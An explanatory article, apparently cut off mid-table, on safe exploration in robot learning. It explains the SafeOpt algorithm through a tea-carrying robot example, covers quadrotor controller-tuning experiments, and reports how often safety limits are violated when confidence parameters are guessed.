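# How Robots Can Learn What Is Dangerous Without Causing Harm

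## Why a robot that learns from failures seems to need failures

Safe exploration is an area of robotics and machine learning concerned with how a machine can learn by trying new actions while keeping every trial within a safety limit with a stated probability. Much of it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error, repeating actions that earn a high score and dropping those that earn a low one. Errors in a simulator do no harm, but a robot that makes them in a kitchen can scald someone or break an heirloom.

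A household robot might need to learn how fast it can carry a full cup of tea without spilling it. A run without a spill shows only that the limit is higher than the speed just tried. If spills are the only sign of danger the robot can detect, it needs at least one to learn that a speed is too fast, but spills are what it has to avoid. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem with a robot that learns to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. When the carton tips over, somebody has to mop up and put it back, and the robot learns nothing more in the meantime.

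"Learning what is dangerous" can mean two things here. The robot may already have the information that spilling is bad and lack only the speed at which spilling starts. Or it may lack the information that something is harmful at all, for example that the vase on the shelf matters to somebody or that the resident is allergic to the nuts in the biscuits. Discovering a harm is harder than measuring a limit, because someone or something must first indicate which quantity matters. Without that information, the robot could measure the vase's tipping angle to a tenth of a degree and still handle it like a plastic bottle.

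Most safe-exploration methods only find the safe limits of a quantity they monitor. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) observe in *A Learnable Safety Measure* that the user typically chooses this quantity, and that it only hints at what might cause a failure. Their examples are the temperature of an engine, a minimum level of performance and the slope of the ground under a rover. In each case an engineer had decided beforehand what would count as trouble. Their own method learns the quantity, but it still relies on a signal that marks each failure. A guarantee from any of these methods therefore covers only the harms that somebody thought to specify, and a robot could satisfy it while causing other harms.

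### Why nothing certifies the first new trial

Even the narrower task is impossible if the robot may assume nothing about how cups behave. Suppose it has carried the cup at 0.2 metres per second a hundred times without a spill, and the next speed to try is 0.3. Two kitchens fit its records equally well: one where the tea stays in the cup at 0.3, and one where it spills at any speed above 0.2. The robot can tell them apart only by trying 0.3, however many more runs it makes at 0.2. So it either never tries 0.3 or spills the tea in the second kitchen. It cannot dismiss that kitchen as unlikely, because that judgement is itself an assumption about cups. Before the robot has any records, the same argument applies to every speed, including the slowest.

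Researchers treat this as settled. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the SafeOpt algorithm, calls safe exploration "hopeless" without assumptions. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) gives two reasons: without a starting point that is already safe, the learner may fail at the first step, and without some regularity in the world, it can judge an action only by taking it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) says an untried action "could lead to paradise or disaster".

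In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) formalize this argument for machines that move through a sequence of states. Their learner starts with a list of all the possible results of each action in each state. It may take an action only if every result on the list leaves it somewhere from which it can carry on safely. These actions form its safe set, which is everything it can currently certify as safe from its data and assumptions. They prove that once this set is as large as the lists allow, it can grow only if the learner rules out a listed result for some action outside the set. Since all the learner's data come from inside the set, those data must carry information about what happens outside it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the world must have some kind of continuity. This condition is fairly loose. A physical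 formula with one unknown constant would also meet it, because trials at low speed could determine the constant for high speed.

A robot could of course shrug and explore anyway. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, worked out where that leads in the extreme case: a learner with a guarantee of eventually acting optimally in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such a learner can never drop an action for good. However badly the action has turned out so far, some environment fits the whole record and yet pays the maximum reward for ever after one more try. So the learner tries everything, again and again. If some course of action carries at least a fixed chance ε of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. With probability 1 the learner either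 destroys itself or ends up unable to, a condition Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated. (The proof assumes that the true environment offers no route to near-maximal reward for ever.)

One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he never found out. A kitchen robot will also have to leave some questions permanently unanswered. It does not have to be optimal in every conceivable world, and the theorem is a good reason not to require that.

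### What the robot must have before it starts

Safe-exploration methods avoid the impossibility argument by ruling out the second kitchen in advance. This requires knowledge from outside the robot's own trials, and this knowledge usually comes in three parts.

One part is a safe seed, meaning the settings known to be safe before learning begins. A setting is whatever the robot can vary. Here it is speed, so the seed might be 0.2 metres per second, which an engineer tested at the factory.

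Another is a graded signal that changes before any harm occurs. For example, the robot's camera might measure the gap in millimetres between the tea and the rim when the tea sloshes highest. A quantity like this, which measures how far a trial is from harm, is called a safety function. The safety threshold is the value that no trial may cross, which could be 5 millimetres here. A trial that crosses it is a violation, even if no tea spills.

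The last part is a limit on how fast danger can grow. Suppose the engineer can guarantee that the gap never shrinks by more than 10 millimetres for each additional 0.1 metres per second. This figure is the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the safety function can change as the setting changes. If the gap is 20 millimetres at 0.2 metres per second, it must be at least 10 millimetres at 0.3, so the robot may try that speed. At 0.4 the gap might be zero, so the robot must not try that speed yet.

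Real measurements wobble, so the robot does not have exactly 20 millimetres to reason from. Many methods handle this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives, for each untried setting, a predicted value and an uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. The model depends on a formula called a kernel, which fixes how closely the results at two nearby speeds should resemble each other. The prediction plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty is the confidence bound, and the multiple goes by the name of beta. If the model predicts a gap of 20 millimetres at 0.2, with an uncertainty of 1, and beta is 2, the true gap should lie between 18 and 22. The robot reasons from the worst case:

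18 mm − (10 mm for the extra 0.1 metres per second) = 8 mm

The worst-case gap at a speed of 0.3 is 8 millimetres, which is more than the required 5, so 0.3 joins the safe set. A speed of 0.35 would have barely passed if the 20-millimetre measurement had been exact, but it fails because its worst-case gap is 3 millimetres. Once the robot has run at 0.3 and measured the gap, it can repeat the calculation from that new point. SafeOpt is based on this principle.

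Sui and colleagues prove that, with a large enough beta, every trial in the run stays on the safe side of the threshold with probability at least 1 − delta, where delta is the allowed probability of at least one violation in the whole run. The proof assumes that the seed, the kernel and the Lipschitz constant are correct. Turchetta and colleagues note that in practice a learner can decide what is safe from the confidence bounds alone, without a separate Lipschitz constant. This method still assumes smoothness, but the assumption is part of the kernel, where a reader of the guarantee may overlook it.

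This caution also puts some good settings permanently out of reach. Suppose the tea sloshes in time with the robot's steps at middling speeds but settles at higher ones. The fast speeds are safe, but the robot can certify them only by working through the unsafe speeds in between. Sui and colleagues show that no algorithm with the same knowledge could certify settings cut off in this way. They therefore judge SafeOpt against the best setting it can safely reach, which may be much worse than the best setting overall.

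More elaborate recent systems use the same ingredients. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) describe prior knowledge as crucial for anticipating danger without harmful trial and error. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious controller that is already safe, assumes known Lipschitz constants, and receives a numerical cost that rises with danger. At every step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the cautious controller took over after the next action. When the sum reaches a fixed budget, the cautious controller takes over. A controller used this way is called a backup controller.

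Wendl and colleagues ran SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions it came to earn roughly twice the reward of the cautious controller and stayed within its safety limit throughout. But that limit was looser than the threshold for the tea, because it caps the expected cost summed over a run. Wendl and colleagues leave high-probability limits on particular states to future work.

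A person can supply some of the missing knowledge during learning. Plaut and colleagues study a learner that has no safe seed but can ask a mentor what to do, and may assume that advice for one situation roughly applies to similar ones. In the worst case, any algorithm for this learner either keeps asking at a steady rate for ever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a family of rules simple enough to learn, the rate of questions and the extra risk compared with the mentor both fall towards zero.

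### When the only signal is yes or no

The graded signal is often missing. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, survey problems in which a failure destroys the measurement along with the object, so the learner finds out that it crossed the limit but not by how much. Human judgement tends to be coarse too. According to Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, feedback from experts in particular often comes only as "safe" or "unsafe".

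If the robot with the tea gets only a yes/no signal, a run that leaves 20 millimetres to spare and a run that leaves half a millimetre both count as "no spill". The record contains no warning before the first spill, and the worst-case calculation above has no number to start from.

One response is to train the robot on recorded failures before it starts its task. Thananjeyan and colleagues teach their robot to recognise danger this way, using a yes/no signal because people can provide it more easily than a graded one. People can collect the examples under supervision, where the failures do less damage, but they still have to cause some real failures, such as tipping over cartons. Bennett and colleagues instead let the learner ask an expert whether an action would be safe before taking it. Under their technical assumptions, the learner never acts unsafely in training, provided the expert's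 answers are right.

How many failures a learner needs without such help depends on whether danger sets in gradually or abruptly. Heim and colleagues simulated a running robot with a springy leg. Their learner builds up a safety function that measures how many actions would still avoid a fall. Along most of the border between safe and unsafe, this number shrank gradually, and the learner found the border with few failures or none. Along one part of the border it dropped abruptly, and the learner had to fail many times to locate that part. Overall, the learner failed in 8% of 500 trials, or about forty times. That is tolerable in a simulator, and Heim and colleagues recommend the method only for machines whose failures are "costly but not critical". Danger can set in abruptly in homes too. For example, a glass in a tightening grip looks the same until it cracks.

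A robot can learn with fewer failures if it learns only about the ones it is likely to run into. If it never has a reason to sprint with a cup, it does not need to know what happens when it does. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) prove that a learned safety limit has to exclude only those dangerous actions that the robot's own controller would prefer to the best safe one. In their simulation of a hovering craft, the learner failed four times in 196 trials and ended up safe from nearly every state where safety was possible, although its map left out 43% of the safe actions. Four failures are few in a simulation, but they would be a lot for a real robot carrying a pan of hot oil.

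When a safety function falls matters as much as how finely it is graded. Heim and colleagues point out that a machine that has not failed yet may already be unable to avoid failing. For example, a robot rushing towards a closed door with a full cup of tea may not have spilled any yet, but it may no longer be able to brake without a spill. A safety function that measures only the current gap between the tea and the rim would still be high at that moment. To be useful, it has to fall while the robot can still slow down safely.

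If a robot receives a graded, early signal of danger, it can learn a lot from a near miss, an event that came measurably close to harm without causing it. A robot pouring tea can learn the cup's limit almost as well from tea that rises to within a millimetre of the rim as from a spill. But robots can't always learn this way. Plaut and colleagues expect a learner to see whether a catastrophe happened but never how probable it was, though they allow that it may sometimes detect "close calls".

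## SafeOpt: tuning a quadrotor's controller without a crash

SafeOpt began as a way to choose medical treatments. Doctors can stimulate an injured spinal cord with an implanted array of electrodes, but they have to choose among many patterns of stimulation. Some patterns are painful or hold back recovery, and nobody can tell which ones without trying them. Similar patterns often have similar effects, so Sui and colleagues reasoned that an algorithm could start with patterns known to be safe and gradually extend its search to similar ones.

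Efficient search algorithms already existed, but they did not account for harm done during the search. Many of them belong to Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the best setting of an expensive experiment in few trials. These methods choose each trial using a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process. One well-known example, GP-UCB, always chooses the setting with the highest upper confidence bound. Settings far from all the data have wide confidence intervals and therefore often high upper bounds, so GP-UCB tends to try settings about which little is known. Sui and colleagues compared GP-UCB with SafeOpt on data from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, with a minimum muscle response as the safety threshold. GP-UCB fell below the threshold fairly quickly, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the stimulation patterns it could possibly certify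 as safe.

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) applied a modified version of SafeOpt to a quadrotor. They describe this as the first use of safe Bayesian optimisation on a real robot.

### One round of the loop

Each round of SafeOpt has five steps. The first is to compute a lower confidence bound ℓ and an upper one u for every setting x, from the Gaussian process's prediction μ(x) and uncertainty σ(x):

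ℓ(x) = μ(x) − beta × σ(x)

u(x) = μ(x) + beta × σ(x)

The second step is to form the safe set. In the original version, this uses a Lipschitz constant L. If h is the safety threshold and d(x, x′) is the distance between two settings, the new safe set is:

S(new) = all x′ for which some x in S(old) satisfies ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

This is the worst-case calculation shown earlier for the tea, repeated from every setting that the algorithm has already certified.

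Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant and used the lower bound at the new setting itself:

S(new) = all x′ for which ℓ(x′) ≥ h

Far enough from any trial, uncertainty grows until this bound falls below the threshold, and the algorithm certifies nothing more. The kernel now determines how far from a trial the algorithm can certify settings, as L did before. In the original version, the bounds can only tighten from one round to the next, so the safe set never shrinks. The modified version lacks this rule, so an unexpectedly low reading can remove settings that the algorithm had already certified.

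Third, the algorithm marks two kinds of certified settings as worth testing. A possible maximiser could still be the best setting, because its upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set. A possible expander could enlarge the safe set if its result reached its upper bound. In the Lipschitz version, a certified setting x is an expander if at least one uncertified setting x′ satisfies u(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h. In the other version, the algorithm adds an imaginary measurement equal to u(x) to its data, recomputes the model, and counts how many new settings it would certify.

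The fourth step is to test the marked setting with the widest gap between its bounds, and the fifth is to add the result to the data and start again. At any point, the algorithm's recommendation is the certified setting with the highest lower bound.

The optimism about expanders is harmless, because it only decides which certified setting to test next. Certification itself always uses the lower bound.

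Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler algorithm that skips the expanders and always tests the most promising certified setting. They ran it on 100 random functions, from 100 starting points each. It was about as safe as SafeOpt, but on average it ended up further from the best reachable setting. It sometimes left mediocre settings near the edge of the safe set untested, even when better ones lay just beyond them.

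### The cup of tea, reading by reading

The original SafeOpt maximises the same quantity that it must keep above the safety threshold. This suits the electrodes, where the goal is a strong muscle response and the danger is a very weak one. But the robot carrying tea needs separate functions for speed and safety, because it should go as fast as possible while keeping a margin between the tea and the rim. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) extends the algorithm to such cases. Each safety function gets its own model and bounds, and a setting must satisfy every safety constraint.

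Take the tea again, with the same 5-millimetre threshold and the same Lipschitz constant, which comes to 100 millimetres for each metre per second. The camera's reading is never wrong by more than 2 millimetres. To keep the arithmetic short, let the fixed 2-millimetre error stand in for the Gaussian process. After a reading at some speed, the fastest speed the robot can certify is:

speed just tried + (reading − 2 − 5) ÷ 100

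The safe seed is 0.20 metres per second, and the robot always tries the fastest speed it has certified so far.

| Speed tried (m/s) | Reading (mm) | Worst-case margin (mm) | Room above the threshold (mm) | Fastest certified speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 | 18 | 13 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 | 14 | 12 | 7 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 0.43 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0.44 |

The robot approaches the limit from the safe side, increasing its speed by 0.13, then 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01 metres per second as the margin narrows. If the reading at 0.44 metres per second is 7 millimetres, the worst case is exactly 5 millimetres, and the robot stops increasing its speed. It has found its top speed without spilling tea or even crossing the 5-millimetre threshold.

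The robot has also stopped a little early. If the true margin at 0.44 is 7 millimetres and keeps shrinking at about the same rate, the real limit is near 0.47. The robot can't use those last few hundredths, because a reading of 7 millimetres might mean a true margin of 5. If the camera's errors are random, averaging repeated runs at 0.44 might cut the error to 1 millimetre, which would be enough to certify 0.45 as safe. SafeOpt does this averaging automatically, because each repeated trial lowers the uncertainty at that setting.

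An overcautious Lipschitz constant makes the robot take more and smaller steps, but it has little effect on where the robot ends up. Between the first two readings, the margin fell by only 6 millimetres, although the constant allowed for 13. A constant that is too low is much worse. If the margin could really shrink by 200 millimetres for each metre per second, the first jump to 0.33 might spill the tea. The next section covers how often SafeOpt fails when people have to guess such figures.

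The robot never finds out at what speed the tea would spill. It has certified 0.44 as safe but not 0.60, and it can't tell whether the tea would spill at 0.60. This hardly matters for carrying tea, but it would matter if someone wanted to use the robot's records as a map of what is dangerous, because speeds outside the safe set have not been shown to be either safe or dangerous.

### Thirty flights

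Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), in a room with overhead cameras that tracked its movements. On each flight the drone had to move to a point one metre away, and the algorithm scored the first five seconds. The controller chose how far to tilt the drone with a simple rule:

tilt = k₁ × (distance from the target) + k₂ × (velocity)

SafeOpt was used to tune the two numbers k₁ and k₂, known as gains. Engineers often tune gains by hand because the best values depend on details that are hard to model. Here, the drone's tilt command went to a proprietary on-board controller, and the researchers did not know how it worked.

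The algorithm could choose among 10,000 pairs of gains, with each gain between −0.6 and 0.1. The researchers deliberately included positive gains, which were certain to cause a crash. The safe seed was the pair (−0.4, −0.4), which flew poorly but stably. Each flight's score penalised distance from the target, speed, tilt, rotation and control effort. The researchers based the safety threshold on the seed's score, so that no flight should perform significantly worse than the seed. They could not set the threshold exactly at the seed's score, because then the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring pair as safe.

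They also had to choose the kernel and beta. For the kernel, they assumed that changing either gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could make a large difference to performance, which forced the algorithm to move in small steps. They set beta to 2.

In 30 flights, the drone's performance never fell below the threshold. The first three flights stayed close to the seed while the algorithm determined the extent of the safe region. It then sampled the region more coarsely to expand it, and finally concentrated on the most promising gains. The best pair gave a fast, smooth response, whereas the seed's response had been poor. Berkenkamp and colleagues show this improvement in a plot of flight paths but give no percentage. They also calculated that ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with gains of (0.1, 0.1), which make the drone unstable, because the model was least certain about that pair.

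The experiment shows that the method can work on real hardware with a small number of trials. It is much weaker evidence about how often the method fails, so the case for a low failure rate depends on the proof and its assumptions. If each flight had an independent 5% chance of a violation, 30 flights without a violation would still happen about one time in five.

The experiment also defined "safe" narrowly, as a score above the threshold. The researchers reasoned that an unstable drone usually scores far worse over a long enough flight, so a decent score implies stability. The score had no term for furniture or people. By the same definition, a robot carrying tea could commit a violation just by moving too slowly, and it could knock a vase off the shelf and still pass if it reached the table on time.

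### The crash that a good score did not prevent

In the 2021 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues repeated the one-metre task with a more sophisticated controller. It had two settings: a time constant, which determines how aggressively the drone moves toward its target, and a damping ratio, which determines how strongly it resists overshooting. This time the score measured only how closely the drone followed its target, with no penalty for effort or violent movement, so it was a poor guide to safety.

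When a threshold on this score was the only safety rule, the algorithm classified increasingly aggressive settings as safe until the drone had a serious crash and the researchers stopped the experiment. Aggressive settings follow the target well, but they also amplify the noise in the position measurements. Performance therefore stays good until the drone loses control, then drops suddenly. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel cannot predict this drop because the kernel assumes that performance changes gradually.

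The researchers fixed this by adding a safety function that gave earlier warning. A drone that is about to lose control tends to wobble around its target, so they required its rotation rate to stay below 0.5 radians per second (about 29 degrees). The limit was tight, since the drone could hardly make the manoeuvre below 0.4. With the extra rule, the algorithm stopped expanding its set of safe settings before it crossed either threshold. It improved the controller by raising the damping instead, which allowed slightly more aggressive settings without the wobble.

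The fix depended on an engineer knowing which quantity gets worse before a quadrotor crashes and having a sensor that could measure it. The SafeOpt algorithm itself did not change. For the tea, that quantity is the margin between the tea and the rim. An equivalent is harder to identify for a robot that helps someone out of a chair.

### What the proof promises

SafeOpt is formally guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − delta, both to complete its run without violations and, after enough trials, to recommend a setting nearly as good as the best one it could have reached safely.

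"Could have reached safely" has an exact definition. Suppose the learner can measure the safety function f to within an error of ε at any setting in a set S. It can then certify every setting in:

R(S) = S, plus all x′ for which some x in S satisfies f(x) − ε − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

Applying this rule repeatedly, starting from the seed, enlarges the set until no new settings pass. The result is the reachable set, and the recommendation must come within ε of the best setting in it. In the tea example, with ε equal to 2 millimetres, the reachable speeds end where the true margin is 7 millimetres.

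The proof also gives an upper limit on how many trials this takes. The limit grows with the number of reachable settings and with 1/ε², so doubling the precision at least quadruples the limit. In practice the algorithm can need far fewer trials, as the 30 flights showed.

For the first half, beta has to be large enough for the confidence bounds to contain the true function at every setting and in every round. In the original analysis, this multiple in round t is:

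beta = √(2B + 300 × γ × log³(t/delta))

Here B limits how complex the true function can be, as measured by the kernel, and γ is the most information that t trials could give about it. Beta grows during the run because each round is another chance for the bounds to be wrong. A fixed value, such as the 2 used for the quadrotor, is a rule of thumb. Berkenkamp and colleagues say a constant beta roughly limits the chance of failure in each round, not over the whole run.

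Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the version of the algorithm without a Lipschitz constant stays safe, provided that beta follows the theory. They do not prove that it always explores everything it could have reached, which is harder to guarantee.

Even the full guarantee does not cover good settings beyond an unsafe gap, such as the fast speeds at which the tea settles again. A later section describes GoSafe, a method for crossing such gaps.

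### Tuning more than a handful of settings

The quadrotor's controller had two gains with 100 possible values each, or 10,000 combinations. Six gains at the same resolution would make a trillion. Basic SafeOpt goes through every combination in each round, and its search for expanders is particularly slow because it recomputes the model for each candidate. Berkenkamp and colleagues saved time by checking candidates in order of uncertainty and stopping at the first expander. With two gains, a round took less than a second on an ordinary laptop, but this shortcut does not make a trillion combinations manageable.

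Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient sample selection for safe learning*, removed the need for the list by rewriting the search for the next trial as a series of standard optimisation problems, which existing software can solve without visiting every combination. They tested this in simulation. Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, then ran an improved version on an industrial positioning system accurate to less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The new version needed about a seventh of the computation of methods that search the whole list, and the system followed its target 30% more accurately than it did with an established safe-learning algorithm.

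Faster computing solves only part of the problem. With more settings, the robot also needs evidence in more directions, and a kernel that describes the function well is harder to choose. The kernel matters more here than in ordinary Bayesian optimisation because the safety of each trial depends on it. The 2021 paper gives both the computing load and the choice of model as reasons why the method mainly suits problems with few settings.

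Later hardware work has not moved far beyond this. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers on real machines. Sixteen of them used safe exploration, on machines including quadrotors, walking robots and rotating drives. The vast majority of the 110 studies tuned fewer than ten settings. Researchers have tuned more than a hundred in simulation, but without requiring every trial to be safe.

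One way around the limit is to reduce the number of parameters before the robot starts learning. Stenger and colleagues cite work in which simulations helped to reduce a search from 50 parameters to two. That is few enough for a cautious learner, but the robot loses any good behaviour that those two parameters cannot produce. Another way is to leave most of the controller alone. Neural-network controllers have thousands or millions of parameters, far too many for SafeOpt to train, but it might still adjust a few numbers around such a network, such as a household robot's top speed and maximum grip force.

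### When conditions change

SafeOpt assumes that a setting tested today will give the same result tomorrow, apart from measurement noise. This is often false in a home, because someone may fill the cup higher than usual or the robot's joints may wear.

The algorithm can handle a changing condition fairly well if the robot can measure it before acting. It adds the condition to the model as an extra input, called a context, which it can observe but not choose. The kernel describes how similar two contexts are, so the algorithm can use data from one to make predictions about the other. In the 2021 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues had their quadrotor fly in a circle one metre in radius, with limits on its tracking error and rotation. It first learned good settings at 1 metre per second. The researchers then treated speed as the context and raised it gradually, always choosing the highest speed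 for which the algorithm had already certified a setting as safe. The drone reached 1.8 metres per second within its limits. The best settings at higher speeds were less aggressive, so reusing the settings from the slow circle would have been unsafe.

The tea robot could treat the level of the tea in the same way, using what it had learned from half-full cups to set a cautious speed for fuller ones. However, the guarantee holds only if the algorithm already has at least one certified setting for each context it encounters. If someone hands the robot a soup bowl and no setting is certified for it, the robot has to stop and ask for help.

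Changes that the robot cannot measure, such as slow wear, are harder to handle. Old data gradually become misleading, and a certificate based on them may no longer be valid. According to Stenger and colleagues, researchers have taken two main approaches. One is to build the expected rate of change into the model, so that measurements count for less as they age. König and colleagues (2021) combined this with safe exploration and tested it in a simulation of a rotating drive whose damping drifted steadily. The approach works well if the user knows roughly how fast the machine changes, but this adds another figure that the user must get right in advance.

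The other approach is to use an ordinary model until a change is detected, then discard the old data. Researchers call this event-triggered because a detected change, rather than a fixed schedule, triggers the reset. Stenger and colleagues report that Holzapfel and colleagues (2024) combined it with ideas from safe Bayesian optimisation to tune the position controller of a quadcopter whose dynamics changed over time. This is one of only two studies among the 110 that dealt with changes over time on real hardware, and both used safe exploration.

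Event-triggered methods don't need a forecast of the change, but they have to detect it, and a robot may detect it only when a trial goes worse than predicted. For a cautious robot, that trial could give a reading of 9 millimetres where the model predicted at least 12, which is a warning but not yet a violation. A sudden change could cause a violation without warning. A reset also discards the evidence behind the safe set, so the robot has to start again from a seed that is safe under the new conditions. A speed that the factory tested on new joints may not be safe on worn ones.

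## How often SafeOpt breaks its safety limit when its settings are guessed

SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if the figures people enter beforehand are right, and some of those are very hard to know. The Lipschitz constant is the easiest to picture, so the cup of tea example can use it to show what happens when a figure is wrong.

### The wrong slope for the tea

In the earlier example, the engineer allowed the margin between the tea and the rim to shrink by up to 100 millimetres for each additional metre per second. Judging by the robot's readings, the true rate near the limit was closer to 67. Suppose a more optimistic engineer had entered 40. The first reading, at 0.20 metres per second, is still 20 millimetres. After subtracting 2 millimetres for the camera's error and 5 for the safety threshold, the robot has 13 millimetres of room, and it calculates the fastest speed it can certify:

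0.20 + 13 ÷ 40 = 0.525 metres per second

The true limit is near 0.47. At 0.525 the tea would rise to within a millimetre or two of the rim, so the robot would break its safety limit on its second trial. If the engineer had entered 30, the robot would have gone straight to 0.63 and spilled the tea. It could not have predicted the spill from its data, because its only reading was 20 millimetres, the same reading the careful engineer's robot started with.

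The robot could measure the slope before relying on it, but that takes trials at two or more speeds that are already safe. Suppose it has readings of 20 millimetres at a speed of 0.20 and 14 millimetres at 0.33, which give a slope of about 46. Starting from 0.33 with that slope, the robot would certify 0.48, which is just past the limit because the margin shrinks faster at higher speeds. If the camera can also be off by 2 millimetres on each reading, the two readings fit any slope from about 15 to 77.

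Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reject the existing methods of estimating Lipschitz constants because a robot that needs the constant to stay safe cannot use unsafe trials to find it. The methods work well enough where a bad trial does no harm.

### What beta should be

Beta, which sets the width of the confidence bounds, is harder to get right. In the earlier example with an uncertainty of 1 millimetre, raising beta from 2 to 10 would lower the worst-case margin from 18 millimetres to 10. The margin would then be 5 millimetres above the threshold instead of 13.

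The original SafeOpt analysis used a formula with large constants. Most later analyses use a tighter one:

beta = B + R × √(2 × (γ + 1 + log(1/delta)))

R is an upper limit on the spread of the measurement errors, and γ is again the most information the trials so far could give. B must be at least as large as the RKHS norm of the true safety function, a measure of how complex the function is.

RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that a given kernel can build. Roughly, the kernel supplies a smooth bump that can be centred on any setting, and every function in the family is a weighted sum of such bumps. The norm is a number calculated from the weights. Suppose the kernel assigns a correlation of 0.9 to the results at two neighbouring speeds, which means they should be very similar. The simplest function that equals 1 at both speeds has a norm of about 1.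 The simplest one that equals 1 at one speed and −1 at the other has a norm of about 4.5, because such a sharp drop requires large weights of opposite sign. By entering a value for B, the user therefore sets a limit on how abruptly results can change anywhere in the range, including at untried settings.

Practitioners have had good reason to avoid these formulas. In a run of 20 trials with delta at 1%, the original formula gives a beta above 360 even if gamma is only 1. If the tea robot's model were uncertain by 1 millimetre, its bounds would reach 36 centimetres in each direction, and the robot could certify nothing new as safe. The later formula is far less extreme, but it requires a norm that nobody knows.

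So researchers picked a constant for beta. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 for their quadrotor, GoSafe used 3, and its successor GoSafeOpt used 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a valid formula. Two years later, Stenger and colleagues still found that most practical applications used a constant such as 2 or 3.

A beta of 2 allows for two standard deviations either side of a prediction, which covers about 95% of a normal distribution. That 95% applies to one prediction at one setting, not to all settings and rounds at once.

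### Two tests with beta fixed at 2

Fiedler and colleagues tested how much this matters on 100 random functions, which they generated to have a norm of exactly 10. A valid beta for these functions is at least 10, since the norm is one of the terms in the formula for beta.

The first test checked only the bounds. For each function, Fiedler and colleagues produced 10,000 data sets, each with 100 noisy readings from part of the function's range. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set and checked whether the bounds contained the true function over the whole range. With beta at 2, the bounds missed the function somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, which is large enough to mean that the bounds almost always held for some functions and almost always failed for others. A user would not know which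 kind of function the robot had.

A miss does not always cause a violation, because the true function may lie above the upper bound, which is harmless, or the miss may occur at settings the algorithm never tries. For the second test, Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each function. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value and started each run from a random safe setting. They also gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope, so that only the confidence bounds could cause a violation.

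On the worst of the 100 functions, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs contained a violation. The average across all 100 functions was 3.95% of runs, about four times what a delta of 1% would allow.

We can't convert these percentages into a failure rate for real robots, because nobody knows the norm of a real robot's safety function. If that function is smoother than the invented ones, a beta of 2 may be plenty. The tests show that a fixed beta can fail badly even when the kernel and the Lipschitz constant are both right, and in practice those may be wrong too. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the model a kernel that treated results as similar over too great a distance, SafeOpt broke the safety limit even with the correct norm.

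Reported runs on real machines have mostly stayed within the safety limit. Stenger and colleagues mention an exception, a 2019 study in which Wischnewski and colleagues reported violations after setting the Gaussian process's parameters wrongly. Engineers commonly choose kernels that keep the algorithm's steps small, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did, and this added caution may be one reason for the good record.

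A record without violations, such as the quadrotor's 30 flights, gives little information about rare failures. If 3.95% of tuning runs contained a violation, a laboratory doing ten runs would still have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none.

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt in practice gives "cautious" behaviour and does not enforce a hard limit, meaning that it avoids most violations but nobody can say in advance how often they will occur. That may be fine for a laboratory drone with spare rotors, but it is a poor basis for telling a family that their robot has at most a 1% chance of crossing its limit while it learns to carry tea.

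### Repairs that still need the norm

Some outside knowledge is unavoidable, so a fix can only replace one assumption with another. The new assumption is an improvement if the person setting up the robot has a better chance of checking it.

The most direct fix is to use a valid formula for beta. Fiedler and colleagues call this version Real-beta-SafeOpt. It replaces γ, which is hard to calculate, with a quantity that can be computed from the trials so far. The user still has to supply B. The table compares the usual fixed beta with three choices of B on the same 100 functions, with delta at 1%. Performance is the function's value at the algorithm's final recommendation, on a scale from the safety threshold (0%) to the function's maximum (100%).

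| Version | Runs that never began exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
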